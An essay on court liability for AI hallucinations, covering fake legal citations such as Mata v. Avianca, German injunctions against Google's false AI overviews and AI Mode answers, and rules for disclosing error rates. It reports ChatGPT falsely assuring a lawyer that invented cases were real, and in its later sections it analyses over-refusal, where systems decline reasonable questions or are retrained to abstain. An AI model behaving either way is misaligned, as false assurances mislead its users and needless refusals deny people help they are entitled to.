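Courts have mostly held people responsible for the invented citations they file. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. It listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It leaves out fake citations that did not come from AI and mere allegations of invented material. It includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

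The total grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The database added about 87 cases a month over that period and has added about 150 a month since. We can't tell from these numbers whether AI tools have become less accurate, because nobody knows how many court filings used AI without trouble. More people may be using the tools, and judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at spotting fake cases.

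*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, was one of the earliest. The plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and could be found in standard legal databases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers continued to defend the citations for weeks.

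Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He found that Mata's lawyers acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after others questioned the citations. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

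Penalties can now be much larger. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, mentions an order for two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, but does not name the case. Some courts' rules now also require checking citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a rule change in one American state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

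### False statements about companies and people

When an AI system makes a false statement about someone, that person is often not the user, so requiring users to check its output gives the victim little protection. German courts have begun to hold the provider responsible instead.

On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled against Google in a case brought by a publishing house and its subsidiary. When users typed the publisher's name into Google's search box, Google suggested the German word for "scam" as a completion. The AI overview above the search results then stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

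Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts generally hold a search engine liable for the pages it lists only after someone has told it of an obvious violation, partly because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court did not extend this protection to AI overviews. It reasoned that people can use the internet without them, and that an overview is Google's own statement because it organises and evaluates what it draws from the sources. The overview in this case also contained claims that were in none of the linked pages.

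Google also argued that users could follow the links and check. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful because a reader could disprove it, and that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify every link. It thought Google could compare its overviews with the underlying sources, which would have caught this error.

Some of the statements were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. The court prohibited them too, because they rested on false facts. It gave Google's free-speech interest less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's convictions.

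By the hearing, the overview no longer contained the disputed claims. The court granted the injunction anyway because it could not rule out that Google's algorithms would produce them again. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The court refused some of the publisher's requests, including one to prohibit a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency, because that claim did little damage to the publisher's reputation and the publisher had not shown it to be false.

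Google plans to appeal. *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company's statement to The Decoder, which described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". A low error rate is no defence to such a claim, though Google's description may well be true. Suppose an overview repeats a false accusation in one search in a thousand. If the searches are independent, there is a 99% chance that the accusation appears at least once in 5,000 searches. To comply with the injunction, Google has to ensure that its system never makes the prohibited statements.

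*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a more recent case, involving a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. In August 2026, a colleague told the doctor what came up in a search for his name and the German word for a suspension from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches, wrote that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned a different former professor. The doctor complained to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either, so he went to the regional court in Aachen, which issued an interim injunction prohibiting the false answers.

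The law is not yet settled. The Munich ruling is provisional (TCI Law, *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*), and so is the Aachen ruling. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on provider liability and points to similar decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry far more weight. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the Munich decision with one from Berlin a few days later and describes the debate as still emerging.

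### Checking, disclosure and liability compared

A duty to check makes most sense when checking is quick. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes and find out whether the case is fake, whichever tool produced it. Lawyers will need to keep checking for some time, even as models improve. If each citation has an independent 1% chance of being invented, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake.

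But people representing themselves, not lawyers, accounted for most of the American cases of fake citations in Charlotin's database, according to an October 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn that Willison quotes. They often depend on free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know how to check a citation or may lack access to the databases that lawyers use. Punishing them is unlikely to make their filings much more accurate.

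If providers had to disclose error rates by task, as Gans recommends, users would know where to concentrate their checks. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools. A lawyer would learn more from separate rates for finding cases, quoting them and summarising them. A tool that quotes accurately but often misstates rulings would need different checks from one that invents quotations.

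Disclosure would not have helped the doctor in Aachen, because he was not using the system. Liability protects people in his position and puts the cost on the company that can change the system. Its main weakness is that someone has to notice the error first. The doctor found out only because a colleague happened to tell him, and most people don't regularly search for their own names alongside words like "suspension". A provider may therefore pay for only a small part of the harm its system causes.

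Liability can also make a provider too cautious. The easiest way to avoid false statements about people is to refuse all questions about them, including a patient's reasonable question about whether a surgeon has lost his licence. Checking answers against their sources, as the Munich court suggested, would block fewer useful answers. But it might not be enough in a case like Aachen, where the system would also have to recognise that a source was about a different professor.

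### How a provider could disclose a flattering figure

Suppose the law required providers of legal research tools to publish an accuracy figure. One provider tests its tool on 1,000 questions from real lawyers. The tool declines 250, answers 600 correctly and makes one false claim in each of the other 150 answers. If every answer contains ten claims, 150 of the tool's 7,500 claims are false. The provider can truthfully report that 98% of the tool's claims are accurate, although one in five of its answers contains a false claim.

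Requiring the provider to count whole answers would not be enough. The provider could add 3,000 easy questions, such as the names of well-known courts, and the tool could answer them all correctly. The share of answers with a false claim would fall from 20% to 4%, even though the tool handled lawyers' questions the same way as before.

The EU Act's preamble urges providers to avoid misleading statements, but a preamble doesn't create duties by itself. A disclosure rule could prevent both tricks with wording like this:

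> For each intended use, and for each main type of task within it, the provider shall state how many cases it tested and how many the system answered correctly, incorrectly, only in part, or declined to answer. An answer is incorrect if it contains any materially false statement. The provider shall select the cases at random from that use before testing and count the system's first response to each.

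A buyer could use these counts to calculate whichever rate mattered, and random selection would prevent the provider from padding the sample with easy questions. Counting only the first response would stop the provider from reporting the best of several attempts. The provider could still hide a weakness by defining the types of task broadly, so it would be better for a regulator or an industry body to define them.

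Such a rule would add to providers' costs. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 results in a row without an error, so covering 20 types of task would take almost 6,000 cases, and the provider would have to test again after any major update. Large companies could easily afford this, but small ones might need to share test sets or accept less precise figures.

People can also misstate what a published figure means when they repeat it. Voss writes that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but the figure comes from Artificial Analysis, whose hallucination rate is not a share of all questions. Voss may also have confused Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon, the Google model with a rate of about 4%. Separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers would be harder to misquote in this way.

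### The case against fixed accuracy limits

Legislators could go further and ban systems that are wrong too often. One objection is that any fixed limit would soon be out of date. A legal limit of 60% on Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate would have banned GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92%, but required no improvement from its successor, Astra, at 51%. A month after Astra's result, the law would have referred to a version of the test that Artificial Analysis had already replaced.

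The EU's "appropriate level" avoids this problem because the standard rises with the state of the art. But it also makes a violation harder to prove than a fixed number would, because a provider can dispute what the state of the art is and which metric should measure it.

Another objection is that a limit on wrong answers rewards refusals. Under a rule that allowed at most 15% wrong answers, Jha and colleagues' original medical model would fail and the version they retrained to abstain would pass, although retraining removed nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones. The retrained model is probably safer if a doctor answers the questions it declines, but if nobody does, some patients will go without correct advice that the original model would have given. Regulators could also require a minimum share of correct answers, but then they would have to keep two numbers up to date for every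 use.

Both objections are much stronger against fixed limits than against disclosure. A rule that requires providers to publish their counts has no threshold to go out of date, and the counts show refusals as clearly as errors. But the rule leaves the buyer to decide how many errors are acceptable, and those errors may harm someone else instead. To save staff time, a university might accept an admissions tool that overlooks 16% of suitable applicants.

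For uses like this, a regulator could require the tool to do at least as well as the procedure it replaces, on the same sample of applications. The standard would not depend on any particular benchmark. It also would not reward refusals, as long as the comparison included the applications the tool passed to staff and the mistakes staff made on them. The university would have to measure its own error rate first, and it might find that its staff also overlook many suitable applicants.
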